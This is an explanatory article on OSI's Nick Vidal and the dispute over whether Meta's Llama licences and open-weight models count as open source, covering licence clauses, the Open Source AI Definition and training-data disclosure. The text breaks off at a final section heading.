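# Nick Vidal on open weights, Meta's Llama licence and openwashing

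## Nick Vidal, the Open Source Initiative and the record of Vidal's statements

Nick Vidal is community manager at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licences against it. He argues that an AI model under a custom licence with restrictive clauses is not open source, even if its developer advertises it that way. OSI makes this criticism specifically of Llama, the family of language models that Meta, Facebook's parent company, offers for download. In his own published statements, Vidal makes it only in general terms.

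### Models, licences and two definitions

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it outputs for a given input. A program called the training code sets the weights by running the model over a huge body of text, the training data. It repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Once the model is trained, the developer decides separately whether to release the weights, the code and the data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and train it further on their own examples, but they cannot recover the full training data from the weights or see how the developer selected and cleaned it. "Open weights" means weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence.

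The licence matters because being able to download something doesn't mean being allowed to use it. Software copyright gives the rights holder the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute a program. In a licence, the holder grants some of those rights to others and attaches conditions. Many projects use one of a few standard licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, so a developer who recognises the name already knows the terms. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, the Llama Community License. Its terms vary between versions of the model, so a user has to read the licence for each version.

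OSI dates from 1998. According to its *Campus Party 2023 25 Years* (2023), a set of slides in Portuguese, OSI hoped that the phrase "open source" would remove an ambiguity in "free software", which some people heard as hostile to business. Its first jobs included writing the Open Source Definition (OSD) and starting a list of licences that met it. The drafters adapted the text from the guidelines of Debian, an operating system built by volunteers. The OSD has ten criteria. Criterion 2 requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Criteria 5 and 6, which the Llama dispute is mainly about, forbid a licence to discriminate against persons or groups or against fields of endeavour.

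No law obliges Meta or anyone else to use the term "open source" as OSI does. In *Open Source and AI*, a slide deck from his time as OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli (2025) describes OSI as a public charity whose individual members and affiliate organisations elect two thirds of the board. By his account, OSI enforces the marks "Certified Open Source" and "Open Source Approved License", but not the words "open source" alone. The influence of OSI's verdict on Llama therefore depends on how far developers, companies and legislators accept it. Maffulli claims that institutions all over the world recognise OSI as the authority on the term, but he also records Meta's reply that there is no single definition of open source AI.

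OSI's position also rests on the four freedoms, which Vidal credits to the Free Software Foundation in Intel's *The Open Source AI Definition*, the transcript of a podcast interview. OSI's *Co-designing the OSAID* states them for AI. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, including to change its output, and share it with or without modifications. The freedoms describe what a user should be able to do, while the OSD gives tests for licences. For ordinary software, those tests are nearly always enough, because a competent programmer needs only source code under an approved licence to exercise the freedoms.

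With AI it is less clear what the source code is. A programmer who wants a word processor to behave differently finds the relevant lines of source code and rewrites them. A model's behaviour emerges from training, so it has no such lines. OSI wrote in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that everyone could agree fairly easily that the four freedoms should carry over to AI, and that the hard part was deciding what the "preferred form" for modifying a model is.

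OSI responded with the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Vidal told Intel that work on it began in 2022, and OSI counts more than 100 participants from 27 countries. Four working groups each took an existing system and voted on which components a person would need to use, study, modify and share it. The systems were the language models Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia and the computer-vision library OpenCV. OSI's board approved version 1.0 in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and what OSI calls "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

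OSI treats the result as a threshold. OSI reported that Maffulli drew a comparison with the Linux and BSD operating systems, which both count as open source although their licences embody quite different models. His slides show a gate with "degrees of deprivation" on one side. Vidal apparently takes the same view. A student asked him whether a company should get some credit for sharing its code but not its data information. According to the student's course-blog entry, *Week 8*, Vidal answered that the definition is already the bare minimum and that there are no degrees of openness. This is the student's paraphrase, but it agrees closely with what OSI says elsewhere.

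OSI's complaint about Meta's licence does not depend on the OSAID, which is young and contested. OSI itself has not treated version 1.0 as final. Its *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026) announces a series of meetings on the definition's future, two years after the release. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, OSI tests the Llama 3 licences against the 1998 criteria and says there is no need to bring in the newer document. Someone who thinks the OSAID is badly drafted could therefore consistently accept that part of the argument.

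### Vidal's roles

Vidal has worked for OSI twice. The Org's directory profile *Nick Vidal* dates the first period to 2017 and 2018, when he was responsible for development and community. He came from the Open Invention Network, a patent-sharing group that protects Linux, where he had been director for the Americas since 2013. From 2021 he worked at Profian, a company in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it. He also chaired outreach for the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project. A second profile from The Org lists him at OSI again from February 2023. The OSI dates are probably only approximate, since they add up to well under the six years at OSI that Vidal mentioned in a public talk in October 2025.

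He returned to run ClearlyDefined, a project that gathers licence information about software components and fills in gaps and corrects errors, as OSI announced in *ClearlyDefined gets a new community manager with a vision toward the future*. So his interest in what licences permit predates the argument over AI. As of October 2026, OSI's *Our team* lists him as Head of Marketing and Community.

None of these is a legal or research post. Vidal told Intel that his part in the OSAID was to hear out people with opposed and passionate views and look for common ground, and that OSI brought in experts on the technical details. His statements are good evidence of how OSI explains itself to developers, but the licence text and OSI's written analysis are better evidence than his interviews of what a given clause of the Llama licence does.

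### The public record

Vidal's known public statements on AI and openness are few:

- May 2023, Sustain podcast. The show notes to Sustain's *Nick Vidal & Masae Shida at FOSS Backstage 2023* (2023), an episode from a conference, list a discussion of AI licensing and of the copyright questions that chatbots such as ChatGPT raise. Meta released Llama 2, the first version OSI objected to, two months later.
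- October 2024, Open at Intel podcast. Katherine Druckman, an open source evangelist at Intel, interviewed Vidal at an event on the day OSI released the OSAID. Open at Intel's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) dates publication to 18 December, and Intel has put out a full transcript.
- March 2025, online talk to a class on open source. Vidal presented the OSAID and took questions. Several students wrote about it on their course blogs within days.
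- 14 October 2025, All Things Open conference. Vidal and Katie Steen-James, OSI's senior US policy manager, held a fireside chat on AI and data governance; the date comes from OSI's *Policy, Data, and AI*. OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) has the conversation in written form, under the heading "Video summary".
- Early December 2025, COSCon'25, Beijing. Vidal gave the opening keynote at this conference of the Chinese open source community Kaiyuanshe and described it in the first person in OSI's *Open Source Without Borders* (2025), a post of 10 December.
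- 17 April 2026, GR-OSS OUT podcast. G-Research's *GR-OSS OUT Podcast* lists a 47-minute episode with the title "Who Gets to Define Open Source AI?", in audio and video.

The Intel interview matters most for the argument about licences because Vidal addresses the subject directly and a transcript records his wording. He brought up "open washing" himself, almost as soon as Druckman asked about AI, and said that many companies announce open source AI while using "bespoke licenses" with clauses that rule the label out. He did not name the companies. The transcript has "KeyHub" in a list of companies where he presumably said GitHub, and "Elew for AI" for EleutherAI, a research group. The general sense of his remarks is clear enough, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of any one sentence.

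Vidal's later appearances deal less with licences. At All Things Open he asked the questions and Steen-James explained the OSAID. His own longer answers were about a data governance conference that OSI had just held. In Beijing he described the history of free and open source software as a response to the restrictions of proprietary software, and he presented the OSAID as requiring the four freedoms together with data information, code and parameters. He also praised China's "Deepseek moment", named after the Chinese company whose downloadable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. The post attributes DeepSeek's success to open collaboration and does not address whether its models meet the OSAID. G-Research's description of the 2026 episode mentions the definition, the exhaustion of volunteer maintainers and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

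### Who has named Llama

Vidal is not known to have said, in his own words, that Llama or Meta's licence is not open source. The Intel transcript, the text of the All Things Open chat, the Beijing post and the description of the G-Research episode do not mention Llama or Meta. The recording of that episode spends three quarters of an hour on this subject, so he may well have named Llama there.

The March 2025 class comes closest to a record of what Vidal said about Llama. One student wrote in *Week 8* (2025) that they were surprised to learn Llama was not open source after hearing it promoted as such, and that someone in the audience had asked why companies go to so much trouble to get the label. Another student's *Week 8* entry (2025) names Llama and DeepSeek as projects whose claim to be open source is murky. A third, in *Week 8* (2025), distinguishes open-weight from fully open source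 models and notes that sharing weights is not enough. The first student most likely learned about Llama from the talk, and OSI had published its second statement on Llama only shortly before. Vidal very likely said that Llama was not open source, or showed it on a slide. But none of the students quotes him on Llama, and "murky" is much weaker than OSI's position, so these notes don't establish what he said.

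The statements that do name Llama come from OSI as an institution. The first, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, dates from 2023 and concerns Llama 2. In it, OSI welcomed Meta's lowering of barriers to powerful AI systems and asked the company to correct its use of the term "open source". In early 2025 OSI published a second, much angrier statement, on Llama 3, in which it accused Meta of promoting the models falsely. OSI lists this statement among its official positions, a category in which only staff and board members can publish, and it vets every text beforehand. Vidal was on the staff and could have contributed to the second statement, but there is no evidence either way. Maffulli, a senior figure at OSI, also criticised Llama directly in his own slides of 2025, which reproduce several of Meta's licence terms.

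Vidal probably agrees with OSI that Llama is not open source. His general rule about bespoke licences covers Llama under OSI's reading of Meta's terms, and he has worked for OSI throughout the dispute. Still, the claim that he says so is an inference from his rule and his employer's position.

OSI's website makes it easy to attribute other people's writing to Vidal. The author archive under his name has eleven pages of posts, many of them by other people. It includes a members' newsletter from December 2025 whose writer mentions serving as interim executive director, a post Vidal did not hold. The entries for 2024, which begin with OSI's *Members Newsletter* (2024), include a series of profiles of volunteers who helped to draft the OSAID. They also include a first-person article by another author, which argues from copyright law that data information is a workable alternative to open datasets.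 A reader who trusted the byline would credit Vidal with that argument. The Beijing post is in the same archive and is certainly his, since it is a first-person account of his own keynote.

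## How the Llama licence measures against the Open Source Definition

Vidal claims that a model under a bespoke licence cannot be called "open source". He also told Intel that under the clauses in such licences "you cannot actually develop something on top of that and redistribute that". The first claim holds up well for Meta's licence, but the second overstates the limits on most developers. It may describe other companies' licences better.

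### Building on Llama and passing it on

Section 1(a) of Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) grants a free, worldwide licence to use, copy, modify and distribute the model and to create derivative works. Under section 5(b), the developer owns those derivatives. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) contains the same grant, word for word. So a developer who trains Llama further on, say, legal contracts may publish or sell the new weights.

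The permission requires the developer to give each recipient a copy of Meta's agreement, keep a copyright notice in a text file and obey Meta's acceptable use policy. The developer can't free later users from Meta's terms by putting the result under the MIT licence. If the developer breaches any condition, Meta may end the licence, and the developer must then delete the model.

The OSI-approved Apache 2.0 licence, like Llama's, requires including a copy of the licence and preserving notices. Llama's licence differs mainly in excluding some people and prohibiting some uses. Vidal's specific description is literally correct for some of the excluded people, since they get no right to build on the model.

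Meta also added a clause under which a licensee loses the licence if it sues anyone claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. Apache 2.0 has a comparable rule, but only for patents. A newspaper that sued Meta claiming that Llama itself infringed its copyright would have to stop using Llama in its newsroom. OSI does not rely on this clause in either of its posts on Llama.

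### The threshold of 700 million users

Every version of the licence from Llama 2 to Llama 4 requires a company with more than 700 million monthly active users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta may grant or refuse it "in its sole discretion", and the company has no rights under the standard licence until Meta agrees. The user count covers all products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not those products use Llama. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it also includes users of the company's hardware devices.

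Meta counts users only once, for the calendar month before a version's release. That month was June 2023 for Llama 2 (Fortune, 2023), August 2024 for Llama 3.2 (*Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*, 2024) and March 2025 for Llama 4. A start-up using Llama 4 that passed 700 million users in 2026 would therefore keep its licence for that version. The clause applies only to a small group of companies that were already enormous at release, and Meta could more or less have listed them by name. Fortune interpreted it as a move to lock out rivals.

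The threshold plainly conflicts with point 5 of the OSD, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups. In its 2023 post on Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) cited it as one of two failures. OSI objected only to Meta calling the result open source, not to its wish to hold back competitors. Point 5 has no exception for small or wealthy groups, and OSI's premise is that "everyone gets to share no matter who you are". The clause affects very few companies, all of them rich enough to train their own models, which probably explains why most developers never notice it.

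### Training other models, and the naming rules

Meta has changed its rule on outputs more than any other term. Under clause 1(b)(v) of the Llama 2 licence, a user may not use the model or anything it generates to improve any other large language model. A team that trains its own small model on 10,000 questions and answers written by Llama 2 has breached the licence, even if it never gives anyone a copy of Llama. "Improve" might also cover using Llama 2 to grade another model's answers. Meta now describes the old rule as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", which is broader than the clause.

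Building language models is a field of endeavour, so this ban violates point 6 of the OSD and the Free Software Foundation's freedom 0, the freedom to use the system for any purpose. The ban is also fairly close to what Vidal described, at least for a developer who wants to build on Llama's output.

The same ban applied to Llama 3, but Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) marks up the differences between the two texts. Since then, developers have been allowed to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta gives the example of a developer who trains a model on data generated by the largest Llama 3.1 model and must release it as "Llama Xxxx". Products that contain Llama must also "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". Meta accepts a mention in the first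 few sentences of an "about" page, but not one on the last page of a four-page article. The Llama 2 licence had neither requirement.

The naming rules are poor grounds for saying that Llama fails points 5 and 6, because Meta applies them to every licensee and field. OSI doesn't mention them in either post. The rules are still a nuisance for a company that wants to sell under its own brand, and the name prefix is odd because it applies even to a model that contains no part of Llama.

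In its second post, from early 2025, the Open Source Initiative mistakenly wrote that the newer Llama licences kept all the restrictions of the earlier ones. They kept the threshold and the use policy, but the ban on training other models ended with Llama 3.1.

### The acceptable use policy

Each Llama licence incorporates a separate acceptable use policy, so a breach of the policy is a breach of the licence. Much of the Llama 2 policy concerns crimes such as human trafficking, fraud and writing malware. But Meta also prohibits uses in fields where people do lawful and often necessary work: the military, nuclear industries, controlled substances, transportation technologies, heavy machinery and critical infrastructure.

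Meta illustrates the last of these with an electric company that manages the grid for the city of Burlington. The company may not use Llama to help manage the grid, even with government certification. It may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid, presumably including drafting letters to customers.

These bans fail point 6 and freedom 0, which was the other half of the Open Source Initiative's case in 2023. It argued mainly that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. It added that work in some of the fields Meta prohibits, including controlled substances and critical infrastructure, could be highly beneficial.

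OSI objected even to the requirement to obey the law, because laws differ between places and some are unjust. An open source licence does not permit crime, but it leaves punishment to the courts, so a person who breaks a law somewhere does not also lose the right to use the software.

Meta says the restrictions help ensure responsible use and address potential misuse. This is a serious reason for the use policy, since a model's mistakes in a control room could get people killed. But the policy mainly restrains those who read and follow licences. It would deter the Burlington electric company but is unlikely to deter a fraudster with a copy of the weights. Meta's reason also does not obviously explain the user threshold, since a company with 800 million users is no more likely to misuse a model than one with 600 million.

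Researchers, government agencies and others with a prohibited use can email Meta to request an exception, which it considers case by case. This may well solve the practical problem for some of them, but the licence still doesn't qualify as open source, because OSI's test is whether developers can decide for themselves "without the need to engage with another party".

### The exclusion of people and firms in the EU

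Meta's restriction on the EU is narrower than OSI made it sound. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights in section 1(a) of the licence from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but only for "any multimodal models included in Llama 4", meaning models that handle images as well as text. Meta confirms that the policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 contain the same restriction, also limited to multimodal models. The restriction is easy to miss because the licence grants "worldwide" rights and the exception is in the policy. A commenter on OSI's forum posted the two passages together to show the contrast.

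In its 2025 post the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of "excluding any persons in the European Union from using the model without explanation". At that time people in the EU could use any of the text-only Llama models on the same terms as people in the US. The exclusion applied to the multimodal models, but Meta's rules allow people in the EU to use a finished product that contains one, and allow an employee who lives in the EU to work with one for a company based elsewhere. OSI was right about the missing explanation, at least in Meta's FAQ, where Meta answers four detailed questions about the exclusion without giving a reason for it.

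OSI's description became more accurate a few months later, in April 2025, when Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, as Llama 4. Both take images as input, so a European developer gets no rights to either. The exclusion fails point 5 in both its narrow and broad forms, because it depends on where a person lives or where a company has its main office.

The Free Software Foundation judged the licence for Llama 3.1, which had neither the EU exclusion nor the ban on training other models. According to the Open Source Initiative, the foundation still found that the licence failed to grant basic rights. OSI lists the failures as freedom 0 and points 5 and 6 of the OSD, though it presumably added the two points itself, since the foundation works from the four freedoms. Llama 3.1 fails because of the threshold and the use policy. Both terms are in every version from Llama 2 on, so the case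 against the label would stand even if OSI dropped the EU exclusion from it.

### Three users under Llama and under Apache 2.0

Three hypothetical companies each want to build a product on a downloadable model. The first is a video platform that has had a billion monthly users since 2022. The second is a software firm with twelve employees and its only office in Lyon. The third is an American electric company that wants the model to help run its grid.

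| User | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 4 | A model under Apache 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video platform | Must ask Meta | Must ask Meta | Must ask Meta | Allowed |
| Firm in Lyon | Allowed | Text-only models allowed, multimodal models not | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Electric company, for the grid | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

Under Apache 2.0, all three must pass on the licence, keep the notices and mark the files they have changed. None has to ask the model's developer for anything. The electric company still has to satisfy its safety regulator, since a copyright licence doesn't override energy law.

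A Chicago competitor of the Lyon firm could build the same product on Llama 4 and sell it to customers in Lyon, because Meta allows companies based outside the EU to distribute such products inside it. The competitor could even have its own developers in a French office write the code. Vidal's remark about not being able to build and redistribute is therefore true of Llama 4 for the Lyon firm but false for the Chicago one.

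### Meta's defence of the label

The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* reported in August 2024 that Meta considered OSI's approach too binary. Meta appeared to believe that a spectrum of openness suited language models better because they are so costly and complex to develop. It also argued that few models met OSI's definition and that none of those was state of the art.

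Meta was responding to a draft of the OSAID that required information about training data, which Meta does not release for Llama. It makes some sense to treat openness about training data as a spectrum. Licences also vary by degree, and Llama 3.1's is clearly more permissive than Llama 3's for anyone who trains models. But Meta can say that its licence is more open than its competitors' without calling it open source. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab, took roughly this position in The Economist. He praised the Llama models as a step in the right direction but said "they are just not open source". His institute makes a competing model and discloses far more about it, so he had an interest in the distinction. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023), EleutherAI had taken much the same view of Llama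 2, welcoming its licence as Meta's most permissive yet but accusing Meta of spreading misinformation about it.

A different defence is that a definition written for software doesn't fit AI. *Case-in-Point* is a thread on OSI's forum about a blog post by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In it, a participant from outside Meta guessed that Zuckerberg might see OSI's definition as a standard for source code only. The participant also noted that in some jurisdictions copyright does not cover the results of AI training, which makes the legal force of any open source licence for weights uncertain.

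The Open Source Initiative has some sympathy with the premise. Vidal told Intel that AI systems are "a different beast" and that analogies with software usually don't help much, and OSI began its 2023 argument by only assuming that the term "open source" could apply to a language model. The difficulty is real in deciding what counts as a model's source code. It matters much less for points 5 and 6, which concern who may use a thing and for what purpose, since those questions apply as easily to a model as to a word processor. Meta's licence also defines "Llama 4" to include the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model. That code is ordinary software under the same restrictions, so the OSD applies to it directly.

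Meta is more cautious in its legal and support documents than in its publicity. On the day of Llama 2's release, Fortune quoted Zuckerberg as saying that "open source drives innovation", but Meta calls the model "Meta's proprietary Llama" in the licences. When Meta addresses whether Llama models are open source in its FAQ, it does not say yes. It describes "a bespoke commercial license", and Vidal also uses the word "bespoke".

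### What Meta releases in late 2026

Meta still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4 under their old terms, but its new models are called Muse, and it licenses them in three ways.

Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is the smallest of the models discussed here, with 30 billion parameters. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which has no user threshold, no list of prohibited fields and no exclusion of Europeans. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the developer Simon Willison called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face, which hosts the download, announced the model as open source in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, was more careful. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes her as saying that Glimmer has "a true open source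 licence without any commercial restrictions". She added that the model is not fully open source, because Meta released only the weights.

In October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), its weights come under a new "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms", which let "many developers" use it for free. Because Meta says "many" rather than all, this licence very likely fails point 5 or point 6, as Llama's does. But Meta calls the model "open-weight" in the announcement, not open source, so OSI's complaint about the label would not apply.

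Meta has kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. Of the three models, the more capable ones have stricter terms. Glimmer shows that Meta can publish a model under a standard licence when it wants to, so the argument over Glimmer is about the training data and code that Meta left out rather than the licence.

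## What open weights leave out of open source AI

Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Meta had given Muse Glimmer a "permissive" open source licence. Developers may use the weights for any purpose, but the model does not meet the OSAID because Meta did not release the training code or describe the training data, so developers cannot find out how Meta made it.

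### The preferred form for changing a model

Without criterion 2 of the OSD, the one on source code, a software company could grant every freedom in its licence and still release only a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs and that people can barely read. The Open Source Initiative carried the idea over to AI in the OSAID, where the "preferred form" for modifying a model has three elements:

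- Data information: a complete description of all the training data, including data the developer can't share. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is public or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.
- Code: the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the model, including the settings, under OSI-approved licences.
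- Parameters: the weights, under "OSI-approved terms". OSI chose the vaguer word "terms" because nobody yet knows what legal mechanism weights need, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

OSI asks for training code because it isn't standardised, so another team needs the developer's own code to continue the developer's work. Open source software doesn't have to come with an open source compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, because, OSI says, compilers are standardised and a programmer can use any available one.

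OSI applies the same three requirements to "open source weights" as to a whole AI system, so a company cannot avoid the first two by releasing only the weights.

### What a user can do with the weights alone

Weights under a permissive licence are very useful, and let many businesses do everything they want with a model. A hotel chain, for example, could download Glimmer, run it on its own computers so that guests' messages stay in house, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a few thousand old emails until it writes in the chain's style. It could then sell the result to other hotels.

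Other jobs require access to the model's training data. Gary Marcus gives several examples in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*. A developer who suspects that text from Reddit makes a model less safe cannot remove it and retrain the model. A scientist can't check whether the answers to a benchmark were already in the training data, and a regulator can't search that data for instructions relevant to bioweapons. The scientist and the regulator would only need to read the data, so the enormous cost of training a large model would not stop them.

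Tracing a bias is harder. Suppose an auditor finds that a model scores identical job applications lower when the applicant has a Nigerian name. With the weights, the auditor can measure the gap over thousands of pairs of applications and reduce it by fine-tuning, but can only guess at the cause. The web text used in training may have been hostile to Nigerians, a filter may have removed most Nigerian websites, or the people who rated the model's answers late in training may have been prejudiced. The auditor could check the filter fairly quickly with the developer's code, but would need the data to investigate the other two explanations.

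The Open Source Initiative makes much the same case in its explainer on open weights, which does not carry Vidal's name. It adds that weights alone may not satisfy regulators, and that they limit outside contributors to "superficial fine-tuning". "Superficial" goes too far. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who track the openness of AI models, describe how DeepSeek made its R1 model by further training an existing set of weights, V3-Base. R1 could reason through problems much better than V3-Base. DeepSeek also published V3-Base, so an outside team with enough computing power and its own training examples could attempt something similar.

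### What OSI means by "open weights"

In the explainer, OSI reserves "open weights" for weights shared "under an OSI Approved License". Llama therefore doesn't qualify even as open weights. Muse Spark Open very likely doesn't either, although Meta calls it open-weight. Meta's usage is the common one. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson also called Llama open-weight in an early 2025 column carried by the Taipei Times.

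In his Beijing keynote, Vidal presented the whole definition as a formula. The Open Source Initiative's slides for the talk say that the four freedoms equal open weights plus open code plus data. "Data" means the complete list of training data and the dataset itself, with a footnote that reads "when legally possible". Everything must be under OSI-approved or OSD-compatible terms. This was standard OSI material, and nearly the same slide appears in a January 2025 deck from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source inside organisations.

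The formula is stricter than the OSAID, which requires a description and a list but does not expressly require developers to publish any dataset. OSI's FAQ divides training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, say where to find public data, say where to obtain or buy data that others hold, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records.

None of the classes clearly covers data that a developer could lawfully publish but would rather keep private. For example, a company might own a million customer-service chats, with names removed, that it regards as a trade secret. The text of the OSAID seems to require only a full description of the chats, while the slide would require the company to publish them. OSI conceded in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that its wording on data and code was hard to parse and had caused "some confusion".

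### Llama, DeepSeek R1 and OLMo

In 2024, volunteers for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested AI systems against drafts of its Open Source AI Definition. OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, passed, and Llama 2 failed. These results are informal. The OSI does not certify individual systems, partly because most of the volunteers couldn't find enough public documentation to finish their reviews.

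| Model | Licence for the weights | Training code | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Meta's own, which excludes some users and uses | Key parts of the process undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None in R1's repository | Undisclosed beyond a few general statements |
| OLMo | Meets OSI's terms | Published | Open datasets |

R1, from January 2025, shows how much a developer can withhold even under a permissive licence. DeepSeek released the weights under MIT, one of the most permissive licences, so the billion-user video platform, the software firm in Lyon and the American electric company could all build on R1 without asking permission. But the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* records no training code, and almost nothing about the base model's data except that it came to 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in Chinese and English. Stanford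 CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquired its data, and quotes the company's statement that it used "plain web pages and e-books", which is too little information for anyone to build an equivalent dataset.

Other companies do the same. In the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a participant complained that the French company Mistral could release weights under Apache 2.0 and benefit from openwashing while withholding the data and code. Mistral's Mixtral was among the models that failed OSI's tests.

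### Vidal and the "Deepseek moment"

A spokesman for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) told Olson that DeepSeek did not provide R1's code "to process and filter and train the data", or information about the data itself. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work would have to start from DeepSeek's paper. OSI also lists a press item from 30 January 2025 reporting that an OSI analyst had confirmed that DeepSeek did not meet the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

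Ten months later, Vidal praised China's "Deepseek moment", which he linked to the "hacker mindset" in his Open Source Initiative post. By then, DeepSeek had opened more of its work. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, another forum thread, the company had released a file system and a library that manages traffic between chips during training, among other tools. It had also considered releasing its full internal engine for running models, but reported several obstacles. In its 2025 conference report, the Open Source Initiative counted R1 among the models whose developers were gradually releasing more training code and infrastructure. Yet as of 2 December 2025, around the time of the keynote, the European Open Source AI Index still recorded no code in R1's repository and no documentation of the data.

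The praise doesn't contradict OSI's verdict, since Vidal was talking about how DeepSeek works and what its releases have done for others. DeepSeek has explained its methods in some detail and lets anyone build on its models. Still, his slides go from a definition that R1 fails to a slide headed "China's Deepseek Moment", without noting that the model falls short. Another slide, headed "OSI's Deepseek Moment", has no explanatory text. Vidal may have made the distinction aloud. If he didn't, some of the audience probably left thinking that DeepSeek's models were open source AI, the same confusion he criticises companies for causing.

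### Whether training data is source code

Many critics think the OSAID is too weak on data. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called the definition "terrible". He argues that developers program a neural network by choosing what to train it on, so the training data is the source code, and that a definition that lets them withhold the data makes no sense.

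Schneier also objected, wrongly, that the OSAID allows secret "mechanisms". It requires the complete training code, as Maffulli pointed out in the comments on the post. A day later, a comment signed "Nick Vidal" stated that the OSAID "advocates for full transparency of the training data, including its provenance". The OSAID does require a full description of the training data, but it doesn't require developers to share the data itself. For example, a hospital could disclose that it trained a model on 200,000 scans, and how it chose them, without letting anyone see them.

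OSI's main reply to the analogy is that people can read the Linux kernel and reliably rebuild it, whereas the results of training are often unpredictable. These differences are real, but they don't show that a developer who wanted to change a model would do so without changing the data.

The working groups' votes on which components people need are better evidence. Members rated training code "required", code for preparing the data "likely required" and the training datasets only "maybe required". But OSI admits that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily. It wanted to see whether a definition without the datasets would still exclude Llama while admitting Pythia, whose training data faces a legal challenge in the US. The votes give OSI's position some support, but OSI chose the cut-off partly with the outcome in mind.

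### Exact copies and equivalent systems

Vidal told Intel that some people believe anyone with all the training data could completely reproduce a model's parameters. He said this was "not possible", and that OSI couldn't let people who insisted otherwise keep flooding its forum.

Vidal is right that retraining a model would not normally produce identical weights. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Even if a second team copies both, chips that add long lists of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which changes how the results are rounded. These small differences grow over many thousands of steps. A team that recorded every random choice and forced its chips to work in a fixed order could in principle get identical weights, though training would be slower, so "not possible" is too strong. OSI's FAQ more carefully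 describes training as "challenging to replicate reliably, even by the system's creators".

But most uses of the data don't depend on reproducing the weights exactly. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, a participant on OSI's forum imagined that every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished. Anyone with the source code could rebuild it at once, but if every copy of Llama's weights vanished, nobody outside Meta could rebuild them. Vidal could answer that even Meta would probably not get the same weights back. But Meta would get a model that worked about as well, while outsiders without the data and code would have to start again.

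Barker (2024) raises a more direct problem for research. To learn how a model would differ without some of its training data, a researcher has to train it again with everything else the same. Suppose a lab wants to know whether medical forums made a model give worse health advice. If it has the original data, it can train several copies with the forums and several without, and measure random variation by comparing copies within each group. If it has only a description of the data, it has to assemble a substitute. It can still run the experiment, but the results apply to its own model, and it can only infer what happened in the original.

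Vidal has shown that the data is not enough for an exact copy. The critics can accept this, because they claim that the data is necessary for studying and changing a model properly. The OSAID doesn't aim at an exact copy either. Its test is whether a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent system", so the dispute should be about how often a description of the data is good enough for that. It probably is when it mostly links to public web pages that are still online, and much less often when the developer bought the data or collected it privately.

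Vidal's point is also a problem for OSI, which promises in its explainer that open source AI "enables complete reproducibility". If exact reproduction is impossible, "complete" can only mean repeating the process and getting a similar model. Even that may be impossible when the developer has withheld some of the data, which OSI allows in a footnote on the same page. OSI makes a more defensible claim in its FAQ, that the definition enables full reproducibility without requiring it.

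### Data that a developer may not publish

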